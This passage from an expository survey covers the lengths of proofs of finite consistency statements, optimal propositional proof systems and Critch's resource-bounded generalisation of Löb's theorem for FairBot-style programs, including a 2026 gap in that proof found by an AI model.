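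Dan Willard went in the opposite direction and, from 1993 onwards, constructed consistent theories weak enough to prove their own consistency. Their basic functions include subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than their inputs. Addition and multiplication appear only as relations, so "x + y = z" becomes "z − x = y, and x is at most z". The theories can still contain much arithmetic, such as every theorem of PA stating that all numbers pass a certain finite check.

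Willard's theories prove their own consistency because an axiom states it. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard showed that suitable weak theories remain consistent when the axiom is added.

The tradeoff is that these theories cannot prove that any two numbers have a product. This blocks D3, because given the code of a proof, they cannot prove that the much larger code of its verification exists. Some versions can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but they then prove their own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a proof system similar to cut-free proofs. A theorem of Solovay's implies that a theory that proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs with modus ponens cannot even prove that every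 number has a successor.

This is a serious limitation for a reasoner who wants to rely on earlier results. A theory that proves only that its tableau proofs never end in a contradiction cannot conclude that it will never prove both φ and ¬φ, because deriving a contradiction from those two proofs requires a cut. So Willard's theories avoid Gödel's second theorem, but they do not provide the kind of assurance about their own theorems that mathematicians would want from a consistency proof.

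### What efficient reasoning proves about efficient computation

PV₁ proves substantial theorems of complexity theory, including the PCP theorem, which implies that for some kinds of formula it is NP-hard even to approximate the largest number of clauses an assignment can satisfy. Logicians have therefore asked whether PV₁ can also settle the field's open problems.

Several results show that it cannot settle them in one direction. Krajíček and Oliveira proved in 2017 that, for every fixed k, PV₁ does not prove that all problems in P have circuits of size n^k. A circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates for inputs of n bits. The result needs no unproved assumption. Oliveira explains a later proof of a similar result by means of a game between a student and a teacher:

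1. The statement has the form "for every n there is a circuit C such that, for every input x, C gives the right answer on x".
2. If PV₁ proves a statement of this form, a polynomial-time student can find C with a fixed number of attempts. After each wrong attempt, an all-knowing teacher supplies an input on which the proposed circuit fails.
3. For every k, some problem in P has no circuits of size about n^k that a student can find in this way. So PV₁ does not prove the statement.

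The third step is a theorem purely about computation. Most complexity theorists expect the statement about circuits to be false, but nobody has proved this. Showing that PV₁ does not prove the statement is a necessary first step toward disproving it.

Oliveira listed the same question for S¹₂ as an open problem. It is harder because S¹₂ proofs can give the student polynomially many attempts in n. The problem remains open, but Ježil and Tsintsilidas (2026) made partial progress in *Parallelism and Adaptivity in Student-Teacher Witnessing*. They extended Krajíček and Oliveira's result to a theory that lets the student propose many circuits at once, but only in a fixed number of rounds. This theory is stronger than PV₁ and weaker than S¹₂, provided that some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits.

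Ján Pich and Rahul Santhanam showed in 2021 that PV₁ also fails to prove a certain very strong average-case lower bound against subexponential-size nondeterministic circuits, which may guess certificates. To illustrate the idea, Oliveira supposes that, for some problem L in NP, an algorithm R takes any circuit of a certain kind and finds an input on which the circuit answers L incorrectly. We can then use R to solve any other problem in NP. To answer a question x, we build a circuit that ignores its short input and gives the opposite of the right answer for x. R returns a short string w on which this circuit is wrong about L, so the right answer for w is also the right answer for x. Because w is short, we can find its answer by brute force.

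A constructive proof that L is hard would therefore make problems in NP easier than the lower bound allows. PV₁ proofs do not yield an algorithm as convenient as R, so the actual argument is much more complicated.

It is less clear that such theorems explain why lower bounds are hard to prove. According to *Efficient adversaries* (2026), several apparent barriers to proving lower bounds on propositional proofs are not real, because researchers in that field assume that the proof system in question is sound. Pich and Santhanam's theorem does not have this weakness, but it concerns an unusually strong lower bound. Oliveira lists weaker and more natural ones for which the question is open.

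Nobody has proved that PV₁ cannot prove P = NP. Oliveira gives a reason why the student–teacher method is unlikely to show this. Witnessing theorems usually still hold after adding to PV₁ every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this polynomial-time check". If P = NP, the statement that a particular algorithm solves SAT is one of these. An argument based only on witnessing would therefore prove P ≠ NP itself.

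Researchers have also recently studied what randomness adds to efficient reasoning. In *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026), Chen, Li, Oliveira and Williams introduce APX₁, which extends PV₁ with a function that estimates how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. They left open whether APX₁ proves that if one function shortens every n-bit string to n − 1 bits and another maps the results back to n bits, at least half of the original strings are not recovered. This is true because there are 2^n original strings but only 2^(n−1) possible shortened ones.

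A random string is therefore an example with probability at least 1/2. Yet Korten, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Approximate Counting and the Provability of Combinatorial Principles* that APX₁ cannot prove that an example always exists, at least when the two functions are arbitrary black boxes. The older theory APC₁, which has a form of the pigeonhole principle as an axiom, can prove it. In the same black-box setting, APX₁ proves no more than PV₁ within a broad class of finite combinatorial principles. A principle in this class is unprovable in APX₁ exactly when some infinite structure violates it. The natural numbers violate the compression principle, because doubling matches them all with the even numbers and halving recovers each one.

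## 1979 to 2026: How long a theory's proof of its own finite consistency must be

Neither PA nor S¹₂ proves its own consistency, but each can prove it up to any fixed proof length. For a theory T of this kind, the finite consistency statement Con_T(n), also written ¬□_n ⊥, is that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. T proves Con_T(n) for each n, because a proof can go through all texts of at most n symbols. Gödel's second theorem rules out only a single proof that covers every n.

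A reasoner who never writes a proof of more than n symbols needs only Con_T(n), so the question is how long a proof of Con_T(n) must be. Friedman asked this in an unpublished manuscript of June 1979. According to Pudlák, Friedman showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, and asked whether polynomially many are enough. In 1986 Pudlák published a polynomial upper bound for a wide class of theories that includes PA and ZF, although the analogy with Gödel's theorem suggests that there would be no such bound.

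### The lower bound

For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence δₙ for which T proves

δₙ ↔ ¬□_n δₙ

Informally, δₙ is "I have no proof of at most n symbols". With n = 10^100 it is essentially the sentence ρ that served as an example of speedup. Suppose that whenever a sentence has a proof of k symbols, T can prove this fact in at most E(k) symbols. For the usual theories E is a polynomial, and T proves that the bound is correct. The argument then follows Gödel's:

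1. Suppose δₙ has a proof of at most n symbols. Then T proves □_n δₙ in at most E(n) symbols. By the equivalence, T also proves ¬□_n δₙ in slightly more than n symbols. Together these give a contradiction of at most g(n) symbols, where g(n) is a little larger than E(n) + n.
2. T is consistent, so δₙ has no proof of at most n symbols.
3. T can carry out step 1 for all n at once. It therefore proves that if Con_T(g(n)) is true, then δₙ has no proof of at most n symbols, and so δₙ is true.
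4. For a particular n, this proof of Con_T(g(n)) → δₙ contains n only as a binary numeral, so its length is polynomial in log n.
5. Combining it with a proof of Con_T(g(n)) gives a proof of δₙ, which must have more than n symbols. So the proof of Con_T(g(n)) itself has at least nearly n symbols.

For example, if g(n) is about n², T needs at least about n symbols to prove its consistency up to n², so it needs at least about √n symbols to prove its consistency up to n.

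The exponent ε therefore depends on the function E. Friedman (2017) recalls in *Goedel's Second* that the original argument took E(k) to be k² and used it twice, which gave n^(1/4). Using it once, as above, gives n^(1/2). Friedman now suspects that E(k) is only k times some kind of logarithm, which would bring the lower bound close to n.

Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. If T had a single proof of Con_T(x) for all x, substituting the numeral for n would give a proof of Con_T(n) with a number of symbols proportional to log n, which is below n^ε for large n. The same reasoning shows that T cannot prove that Con_T(x) is true for all x in a definable cut I, which is the stronger theorem needed for Wilkie and Paris's result about Robinson arithmetic. Pudlak shows, by shortening the cut, that T proves I(n) in O((log n)²) symbols, so if T could prove the statement about I, Con_T(n)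 would again have too short a proof.

The bound also has a consequence for nonstandard models. Given a countable nonstandard model of PA with infinite elements a and c, where c is at most a, Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *On the Structure of Initial Segments of Models of Arithmetic*, construct another model of PA that agrees with the first up to a but contains a proof of a contradiction in PA of length at most a^c. Because c can be arbitrarily small among the infinite elements, the facts about numbers up to a do not settle whether PA is consistent up to lengths only slightly beyond every fixed power of a.

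### Partial truth definitions

The natural way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is false. T cannot do this for all its formulas at once, because arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences. But T can define truth for formulas of depth at most n, where depth measures how deeply connectives and quantifiers are nested, and a proof of n symbols contains only such formulas.

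The definition starts with equations, which have depth 0. Suppose the formula Tr_d defines truth up to depth d. At the next depth, "A and B" is true if both A and B are true, ¬A is true if A is not, and ∃x A is true if A is true for some value of x. If Tr_(d+1) were written out directly, it would contain several copies of Tr_d, and the formulas would grow exponentially. The rewriting that kept the sentences Dₙ short in Presburger arithmetic reduces these copies to one, so the length of Trₙ is polynomial in n.

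For a theory with finitely many axioms, the proof of Con_T(n) then goes as follows:

1. T proves that its axioms are true according to Trₙ and that every rule preserves truth. These proofs have length polynomial in n.
2. Let ψ(x) be "every formula in a proof of at most x symbols and depth at most n is true". ψ(0) is trivial, and by step 1, ψ(x) implies ψ(x + 1).
3. Using this implication n times gives ψ(n).
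4. According to Trₙ, 0 = 1 is false. So no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1.

PA has infinitely many axioms, but induction for formulas containing Trₙ shows that all its induction axioms up to depth n are true. The proofs for different n do not combine into one proof of PA's consistency, because each uses a different truth definition.

A proof of polynomial length is much shorter than one by exhaustive search. Doubling n squares the number of texts to check but multiplies a polynomial such as n³ only by eight.

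In 1987 Pudlák nearly closed the gap between the bounds for a calculus that includes Rosser's C-rule. After proving ∃x φ(x), this rule allows a proof to introduce a new name c and assert φ(c). Later lines can then refer to c without repeating φ. For this calculus, Pudlák gives these bounds on the shortest T-proof of Con_T(n):

- It has at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols.
- If T is sequential and has finitely many axioms, it has at most a constant times n symbols.

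A sequential theory is, roughly, one that can code any finite sequence of its objects. Even very weak theories of arithmetic and sets can do this. When n is a million, n/(log n)² is about 2,500 with base-2 logarithms, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about 400, ignoring the unspecified constants. The bounds do not settle whether T can prove Con_T(n) in fewer than n symbols. The outcomes of some games between programs that search for proofs depend on these bounds. For ordinary calculi, Pudlák's survey gives a lower bound of n^ε and a polynomial upper bound. It is not known whether the C-rule shortens proofs.

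The linear upper bound needs two further ideas. The first is to rearrange a proof of n symbols so that its formulas have depth only about √n. The basic facts about truth up to depth d have proofs of about d² symbols, so when d = √n these proofs have about n symbols. The second is to shorten the cut that ψ defines, which replaces the n uses of modus ponens with far fewer steps. The lower bound is so close that neither idea can be improved much.

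### The speedup of Gödel–Bernays set theory

If we add to T the axiom that T is consistent, Con_T(n) follows by substitution, with a proof of length O(log n) compared with at least n^ε in T. Finite consistency statements therefore give explicit examples of the speedup that Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem guarantees. They also explain the speedup of Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) over ZF.

GB adds variables for classes to ZF, here taken with the axiom of choice. It proves no new sentences about sets, so it does not prove that ZF is consistent. However, Solovay found a definable cut I in GB such that GB proves Con_ZF(x) for every x in I. His proof constructs in GB a kind of model of ZF together with a definition of truth in it. This definition has quantifiers over classes, and GB does not allow induction for such formulas, so GB cannot conclude that ZF has no contradiction of any length.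 It can prove only that the lengths for which it has ruled out a contradiction include 0 and are closed under adding 1, which is all that a cut requires.

Let t(n) be a tower of n 2's. Repeatedly shortening I gives a GB proof of I(t(n)), and so of Con_ZF(t(n)), in O(n²) symbols. By the lower bound, a ZF proof of the same sentence needs at least t(n)^ε symbols. So some sentences with GB proofs of m symbols have no ZF proof shorter than a tower of exponentials whose height is proportional to √m. According to Pudlak, Solovay proved in 1990 that the speedup is never greater than a tower of this kind.

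### The finite consistency of stronger theories

A T-proof of Con_T(n) does not help someone who doubts T, since an inconsistent theory would prove it too. Pudlák makes this point about Gödel's theorem itself. What matters, in his view, is not that a theory fails to prove its own consistency but that no theory proves the consistency of all other consistent theories. The finite analogue is a conjecture:

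**For every theory S there is a consistent theory T such that no polynomial bounds the length of S-proofs of Con_T(n).**

A stronger conjecture is that this happens whenever T proves that S is consistent. Write T⁺ for T with the added axiom that T is consistent. The simplest case is that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_(T⁺)(n). Pudlák raised this as a problem in 1986.

A partial result is known. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) shows that an algorithm can construct T-proofs of Con_T(n) in polynomial time, and that S¹₂ proves that the algorithm always works. T⁺ cannot prove that any method yields a T-proof of Con_(T⁺)(n) for every n. T⁺ proves that T is consistent, and hence that T never proves a false sentence of this kind, because T could refute the sentence by checking a counterexample. So if T⁺ proved that such a method works, it would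 also prove Con_(T⁺)(n) for all n at once, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem. Short proofs might still exist, but T⁺ could not prove in general that they do.

If S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), and R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), then R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). So if every T had polynomial-length proofs of Con_{T⁺}(n), it would also have them for (T⁺)⁺ and for any fixed number of further steps.

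The first conjecture implies that the polynomial upper bound fails for some theories with infinitely many axioms. Suppose S has no short (polynomial-length) proofs of Con_T(n). Let S′ be S plus, for each number N, the axiom that N does not code a T-proof of a contradiction. S already proves each of these axioms, so S′ has the same theorems. But short S′-proofs of Con_(S′)(n) would yield short S-proofs of Con_T(n), so S′ has no short proofs of its own finite consistency.

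### Slow consistency

Pavel Hrubeš used an artificial sentence to show that a theory can have short proofs of an axiom's finite consistency even when it cannot prove the axiom. Let S be a sequential theory with finitely many axioms, and let T be any consistent extension of S, however strong. Hrubeš constructed a true sentence φ that T does not prove, although S has proofs of length polynomial in n that S + φ has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols.

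The sentence φ states that for every T-proof of φ, there is an S-proof of ¬φ at most exponentially longer. S can prove, case by case, that none of the fewer than n shortest candidates is a T-proof of φ. If S had a proof of ¬φ of at most n symbols, that proof would be short enough to make φ true, and S could prove this. S would then have a polynomial-length proof of a contradiction, which its short proofs of finite consistency rule out.

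Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, found a natural example. It uses the slow consistency statement for PA, which Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced in 2013. Let F be F_ε₀, the fast-growing function that also appears in the lower bound for Paris–Harrington proofs. The statement is

for every x, if F(x) has a value, then PA with induction only for Σₓ formulas is consistent.

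F has a value for every input, so slow consistency is true exactly when PA is consistent. But PA does not prove that F always has a value, which makes slow consistency weaker than ordinary consistency. PA does not prove slow consistency, and PA with slow consistency as an axiom does not prove ordinary consistency. Reaching ordinary consistency requires iterating slow consistency ε₀ times, where ε₀ is the infinite ordinal that measures the strength of PA.

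Freund and Pakhomov prove that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA plus slow consistency. The argument has two parts:

1. A weak fragment of PA proves that if F(x) has a value, then PA plus slow consistency has no contradiction of at most x symbols. Substituting n for x adds only O(log n) symbols.
2. For each n, PA proves in polynomial length that F(n) has a value.

Part 2 uses Gentzen's method for proving induction along longer and longer infinite orderings, because F(n) is far too large to calculate. Each step replaces a formula by a more complex one, much as in the shortening of cuts, and the usual rewriting keeps the formulas from growing exponentially. The proofs need more complex induction as n grows, and they would be enormous with Σₙ-induction alone.

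This method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture, because part 1 fails for ordinary consistency. Suppose PA proved that if F(x) has a value, then PA⁺ has no contradiction of at most x symbols. PA also proves that, for every n, PA has a proof that F(n) has a value. So PA would prove that, for every n, PA has a proof of Con_(PA⁺)(n), and PA⁺ would then prove its own consistency, as in the argument about T⁺ above.

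### Optimal proof systems

Nobody has proved either conjecture, and a proof would settle major questions in complexity theory. Propositional logic connects the conjectures to these questions. In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a propositional proof system as any polynomial-time method of checking proofs that accepts proofs of all tautologies and of nothing else. They showed that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. A system is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system.

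Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories*, proved that the following statements are equivalent:

- Some true theory S with finitely many axioms has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent theory T with finitely many axioms.
- Some propositional proof system is optimal.

The polynomial in the first statement may depend on T. To get an optimal system from S, we count an S-proof of "t is a tautology" as a propositional proof of t. Let Q be any other proof system, and suppose it has an n-symbol proof of t. Let T be a basic theory of arithmetic with the added axiom that Q proves only tautologies.

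1. By checking the Q-proof and using the new axiom, T proves that t is a tautology.
2. If some assignment made t false, T could also prove that t is not a tautology, by evaluating t. T would then have a contradiction of at most m symbols, where m is polynomial in n.
3. S has a short proof of Con_T(m), and it can carry out steps 1 and 2. So S proves in polynomial length that t is a tautology.

Conversely, suppose P is an optimal proof system and T is any consistent theory. For each n, a propositional formula of length polynomial in n expresses that no text of at most n symbols is a T-proof of a contradiction. These formulas are tautologies and easy to recognise, so a proof system that accepts them as axioms has short proofs of them. Because P is optimal, it has short proofs of them too. A theory with the axiom that P proves only tautologies can verify these proofs and so prove Con_T(n). *Toward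 a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) points out that such a theory may have much shorter proofs than P.

A system with polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies would be optimal. So if there is no optimal system, then NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. Both of Pudlák's conjectures imply these inequalities. It is unknown whether NP ≠ coNP rules out an optimal system, since one might exist even if some tautologies have only long proofs in it. Krajíček and Pudlák also show that an optimal system exists if NEXP = coNEXP, the analogue of NP = coNP for exponential time. This weaker assumption is enough because each theory T contributes only one formula for each n.

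A parallel theorem concerns finding the proofs. A proof system is p-optimal if polynomial-time algorithms can translate proofs from every other system into it. Such a system exists if and only if there is a theory S such that, for every theory T, some algorithm constructs S-proofs of Con_T(n) in polynomial time. It also exists if and only if some algorithm for recognising tautologies is at most polynomially slower, on every tautology, than any other correct algorithm.

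If the theory S in the first statement existed and its polynomials were small, it would realise a modest form of Hilbert's programme. One weak theory could certify, for every consistent theory, that no proof short enough for a person or computer to reach leads to a contradiction. Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured that this is impossible.

### How strong is the evidence?

Pudlák admits that the conjectures have no formal supporting evidence. He argues from experience that larger classes of formulas usually make proof systems stronger, and that there seems to be no limit to how expressive formulas can become. He compares such conjectures to working axioms like the widely used Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms for 3-SAT refuted in October 2026. For strong systems such as extended Frege, nobody has even found tautologies that lack short proofs, so extended Frege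 itself might be optimal.

Results about oracles explain some of the difficulty. An oracle is a device that answers questions about membership in a fixed set in one step. Many proofs in complexity theory remain valid if every machine receives the same oracle. Krajíček and Pudlák constructed an oracle relative to which no optimal proof system exists, but one does exist relative to any oracle that makes NP equal to coNP. A proof that remains valid with every oracle therefore cannot settle whether an optimal proof system exists.

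An oracle also separates two related conjectures. The first states that, among pairs of NP sets with no common element, there is no complete pair, meaning one to which all the others translate in polynomial time. It implies that tautologies have no optimal proof system. The second states that satisfiable formulas have no p-optimal proof system. Satisfiable formulas always have short proofs, because a satisfying assignment is one, but translating proofs from one system into another may be hard. For example, a system could accept the formula "n is composite" as soon as a fast test confirms it. Translating that proof into a satisfying assignment would mean factoring n. *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) gives an oracle relative to which there is no complete pair, yet satisfiable formulas do have a p-optimal system. So an argument that works relative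 to every oracle cannot derive the second conjecture from the first.

The main question was still open in 2026. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) lists it first among its questions. One way to rule out an optimal proof system is to find a computable procedure that turns any proof system into a better one, with short proofs of tautologies that had only long proofs before. *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) studies Khaniki's question of whether such a procedure must exist if no system is optimal. Krajíček and Pudlák had posed a similar problem for theories in 1989, with T⁺ as a candidate for the theory whose finite consistency is hard to prove in T.

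*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) assumes that no optimal system exists and derives a more specific family of hard statements from a sequence of theories U₁, U₂, U₃, …, each adding one further axiom to S¹₂ with exponentiation. For every proof system P, the finite consistency statements of Uₖ have no polynomial-length P-proofs once k is large enough. The required k depends on P, so the result does not identify one theory whose finite consistency is hard for every proof system.

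## 2012 to 2026: Löb's theorem with a proof budget

The finite consistency statement Con_T(n) is equivalent to □_n ⊥ → ⊥. Replacing ⊥ with an arbitrary sentence φ gives bounded reflection, □_n φ → φ, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length. A program that searches for proofs has to stop after a finite search, so what it can prove about its own search has this bounded form.

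Löb's argument does not carry over directly to such a limit, because it relies on a theory's theorems being closed under modus ponens. The set of sentences with proofs of at most a million symbols is not closed in this way. If φ and φ → ψ each have a proof of 600,000 symbols, the shortest proof of ψ may have more than a million. Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* raises the more general suspicion that Löb's theorem may apply only to reasoners with infinite resources. Only an infinite set can have a proper part of the same size as the whole, so a finite reasoner may be unable to contain a complete enough model of itself for the theorem to apply.

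### Why one fixed budget is not enough

The test case is FairBot_k playing against a copy of itself. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, so □_k φ → φ follows from the program's definition. Without the limit, the definition would give □φ → φ, and φ would follow by Löb's theorem. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* points out that with k = 10^100 the definition gives only the bounded statement, which is too weak for Löb's theorem to apply.

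The hypothesis □_K φ → φ is so weak that PA proves it for every sentence φ and every fixed number K. PA decides □_K φ by exhaustive search, so it proves either φ or ¬□_K φ, and each of these implies □_K φ → φ. Since this holds even when φ is 0 = 1, a rule that inferred φ from □_K φ → φ would make PA inconsistent.

The two cases differ in how long a proof of □_K φ → φ must be. For 0 = 1, it needs at least K^ε symbols, by the lower bound on finite consistency statements. For FairBot, a proof in PA only involves unfolding the definition of the program and writing out K, which takes O(log K) symbols. So a bounded version of Löb's theorem must account for the length of the proof of its assumption.

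In 2012, participants in the online forum LessWrong worked out such an account for Gödel's second theorem. They soon discovered that their result was essentially Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound on the length of finite consistency proofs, with its small terms written out. They expected a bounded Löb's theorem to follow easily.

To get one, we can replace 0 = 1 by φ throughout. As in that lower bound, let E(n) be the number of symbols a theory needs to verify a proof of n symbols. Let m be E(n) + n plus small terms that depend on log n and the length of φ. If the theory proves □_m φ → φ in slightly fewer than n symbols, then it proves φ in about m symbols. The assumption must therefore have a proof much shorter than the proofs it is about. How much shorter depends on E, which the participants guessed was at most quadratic. They noted that E depends on the format of proofs. If a step may refer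 to any earlier line, checking it can involve a search through the whole proof. If each step may use only the text next to it, checking is faster, but proofs are longer because text has to be repeated.

### Critch's theorem

According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, many people expected programs such as FairBot_k to cooperate with their copies, but Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof and had begun to doubt the claim. Pudlák's results did not quite apply because a sentence about such a program usually mentions the program's budget, k, and so changes when k does. Critch therefore treats k as a variable and asks for a single proof that covers every k. The proof appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal as Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*.

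Let S be PA or a stronger theory, let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough, in a sense explained below.

**Theorem (Critch).** If S proves ∀k[□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)], then there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

The variable k solves the problem with fixed budgets because it forces the proofs of the individual assumptions to be short. The general statement has a single proof of fixed length, and substituting a numeral for k adds only O(log k) symbols, far fewer than k. When p(k) is 0 = 1 and f(k) is k, S cannot prove the general statement, because it would be the consistency of S.

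The conclusion also implies that the program's proof search will succeed. Substituting a numeral for k in the proof of "p(k) for all k > k̂" gives a proof of p(k) with O(log k) symbols, which is within a budget of k when k is large.

### Four properties and their costs

The proof uses bounded versions of the derivability conditions. Critch assumes four properties of S:

- **Implication distribution.** If φ → ψ has a proof of a symbols and φ has a proof of b symbols, then ψ has a proof of about a + b symbols. This is D2 with lengths.
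- **Quantifier distribution.** If ∀k φ(k) has a proof of N symbols, then for each k, φ(k) has a proof of N + O(log k) symbols. The original conditions had no need for this property.
- **Bounded necessitation.** If φ has a proof of n symbols, then □_n φ has a proof of at most E(n) symbols. This is D1 with lengths.
- **Bounded inner necessitation.** S proves that if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then □_n φ has a proof of at most E(n) symbols. This is D3 with lengths.

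S must also be able to prove the two distribution properties, because the argument takes place inside S. Critch leaves the function E general but estimates that it is linear.

The theorem requires f(k) to outgrow E(C log k) for every constant C. If E is linear, any f that grows faster than log k meets this requirement. If E(n) were 2ⁿ, then with base-2 logarithms E(C log k) would be k^C, and a budget of f(k) = k would be too small.

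The last ingredient is a diagonal lemma with a parameter. For every formula A(x, k) there is a formula λ(k) such that S proves, for all k at once,

λ(k) ↔ A(code of λ(k), k)

Here "code of λ(k)" means the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral for k into λ. The construction is the same as in the ordinary lemma, except that k is a free variable, so one proof of the equivalence covers every k.

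### The proof with its lengths

The condition on f lets us choose a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Each of the following lines is a theorem of S.

1. For all k, λ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} λ(k) → p(k)). This comes from the diagonal lemma, and its proof has a fixed length.
2. For each k, the implication λ(k) → (□_{g(k)} λ(k) → p(k)) has a proof of O(log k) symbols. This follows from line 1 by bounded necessitation and quantifier distribution.
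3. Suppose λ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Then □_{g(k)} λ(k) → p(k) has a proof of g(k) + O(log k) symbols, by implication distribution.
4. Under the same supposition, □_{g(k)} λ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) symbols, by bounded inner necessitation.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give a proof of p(k) with g(k) + E(g(k)) + O(log k) symbols.
6. When k is above some number k₁, this total is at most f(k). So for all k > k₁, □_{g(k)} λ(k) → □_{f(k)} p(k).
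7. By the assumption of the theorem, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k). So for all k > k₁, □_{g(k)} λ(k) → p(k).
8. By line 1, λ(k) is therefore true for all k > k₁. The proof up to this point has some fixed length N.
9. So for each k > k₁, λ(k) has a proof of N + O(log k) symbols, again by bounded necessitation and quantifier distribution.
10. When k is above some number k̂, this is at most g(k). So for all k > k̂, □_{g(k)} λ(k).
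11. By lines 7 and 10, p(k) is true for all k > k̂.

The proof has the same structure as Löb's original, but it must also satisfy two length conditions. In line 6, the budget f(k) must be large enough to cover the lengths accumulated in lines 3 to 5. In line 10, the proof of λ(k) must fit within g(k), the limit that appears in λ(k) itself.

FairBot_k needs the case f(k) = k. To see where the threshold comes from, suppose that E(n) is 10n and that the logarithmic terms, including N, never exceed 100 log₂ k. These constants are invented and surely too small. Let g(k) be √k. The total in line 5 is at most 11√k + 100 log₂ k, which is less than k once k is above about 1,500. Line 10 needs 100 log₂ k to be at most √k, which is true only once k reaches about five million. Replacing 100 with 1,000 raises this threshold to about 900 million. The threshold depends mainly on N, the length of a proof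 that includes S's entire verification that it can check its own proofs.

### Could the threshold be a nonstandard number?

A few months after the preprint appeared, Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be true but doubted that it was useful. First-order axioms cannot exclude nonstandard models, so an agent that reasons in PA cannot be sure that its numbers are the ordinary ones. In a nonstandard model, the number k̂ in the theorem might be larger than every ordinary number. FairBot_k would then cooperate only for values of k that nobody could ever give it.

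The answer depends on the order of the quantifier and the provability claim. In both the theorem and Stevens's own formula for it, "there is a k̂" comes before "S proves". The theorem is a statement of ordinary mathematics about which finite texts are proofs in S. In it, k̂ is a particular number whose numeral appears in the sentence S proves, and a nonstandard number has no numeral. Stevens gets a nonstandard threshold by interpreting the whole statement in the model, including the part outside the provability sign.

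Stevens also worries about nonstandard proofs, which count as proofs in a model although they are infinitely long from our point of view. These do not arise for ordinary k, because the budget f(k) is then an ordinary number too. Only finitely many texts fit within that budget, and the same ones are proofs in every model.

The objection would be harder to answer if S proved only the sentence "there is a k̂ such that p(k) for all k > k̂". If S is PA, an ordinary k̂ would still exist, because PA proves only true sentences. This can fail if S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Let p(k) be "some number up to k codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". This theory proves that p(k) is true for all k above some k̂, although p(k) is false for every ordinary k.

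### The gap that an AI model found in 2026

In July 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine was collecting open problems for his survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026). Anthropic's model Fable had produced about 200 pages of them in one night, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was checking whether they were well posed and unsolved. While examining a problem about bounded versions of Löb's theorem, Sol found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. Critch announced a corrected hypothesis on 28 July.

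Levine does not describe the gap but later refers to "the internal domination required" by the theorem. One function dominates another if it is eventually larger, and "internal" suggests that S itself has to prove this. That fits lines 6 and 10, which both state an inequality for all k above some number and are both supposed to be theorems of S. The preprint's argument establishes that the inequalities are true, but not that S proves them. S can prove the inequality for any single k by calculating both sides, but an inequality can hold for all large k without S being able to prove that it does.

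The function g can be chosen so that S proves the inequality in line 10. Line 6 depends on f, and here the theorem is false if we require only that f really does grow fast enough. Let q(k) be the sentence "no number up to k codes an S-proof of 0 = 1", and define f by a program that checks q(k):

- If q(k) is true, f(k) = k.
- If q(k) is false, f(k) = 0.

S is consistent, so q(k) is always true and f(k) is always k. This satisfies the growth condition for a linear or polynomial E. S also proves □_{f(k)} q(k) → q(k) for all k, because if q(k) were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. By the theorem, S would then prove q(k) for all k above some k̂. This implies that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, so S would prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

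The argument fails at line 6 because S cannot prove that f never drops to 0. In some nonstandard models of S, f does drop to 0, at an element that codes a contradiction in the model. So nonstandard numbers do affect the theorem, but through the growth of f rather than through the threshold, which was Stevens's concern.

Any correct version of the theorem must exclude such functions. It is enough to require that S prove the inequality in line 6 for all k above some specific number. This requirement has little effect on the intended applications. When f(k) is k and E is a polynomial, the condition is that k eventually exceeds every fixed power of log k, which PA can prove.

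### A computer-checked proof with a polynomial of degree 16

The argument still rests on bounded inner necessitation, which Critch had assumed without proving it for a particular theory. In a 2022 paper on programs that read each other's source code, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell stated the assumption in its linear form, in which S can check a proof of n symbols with a proof at most a constant times n symbols long.

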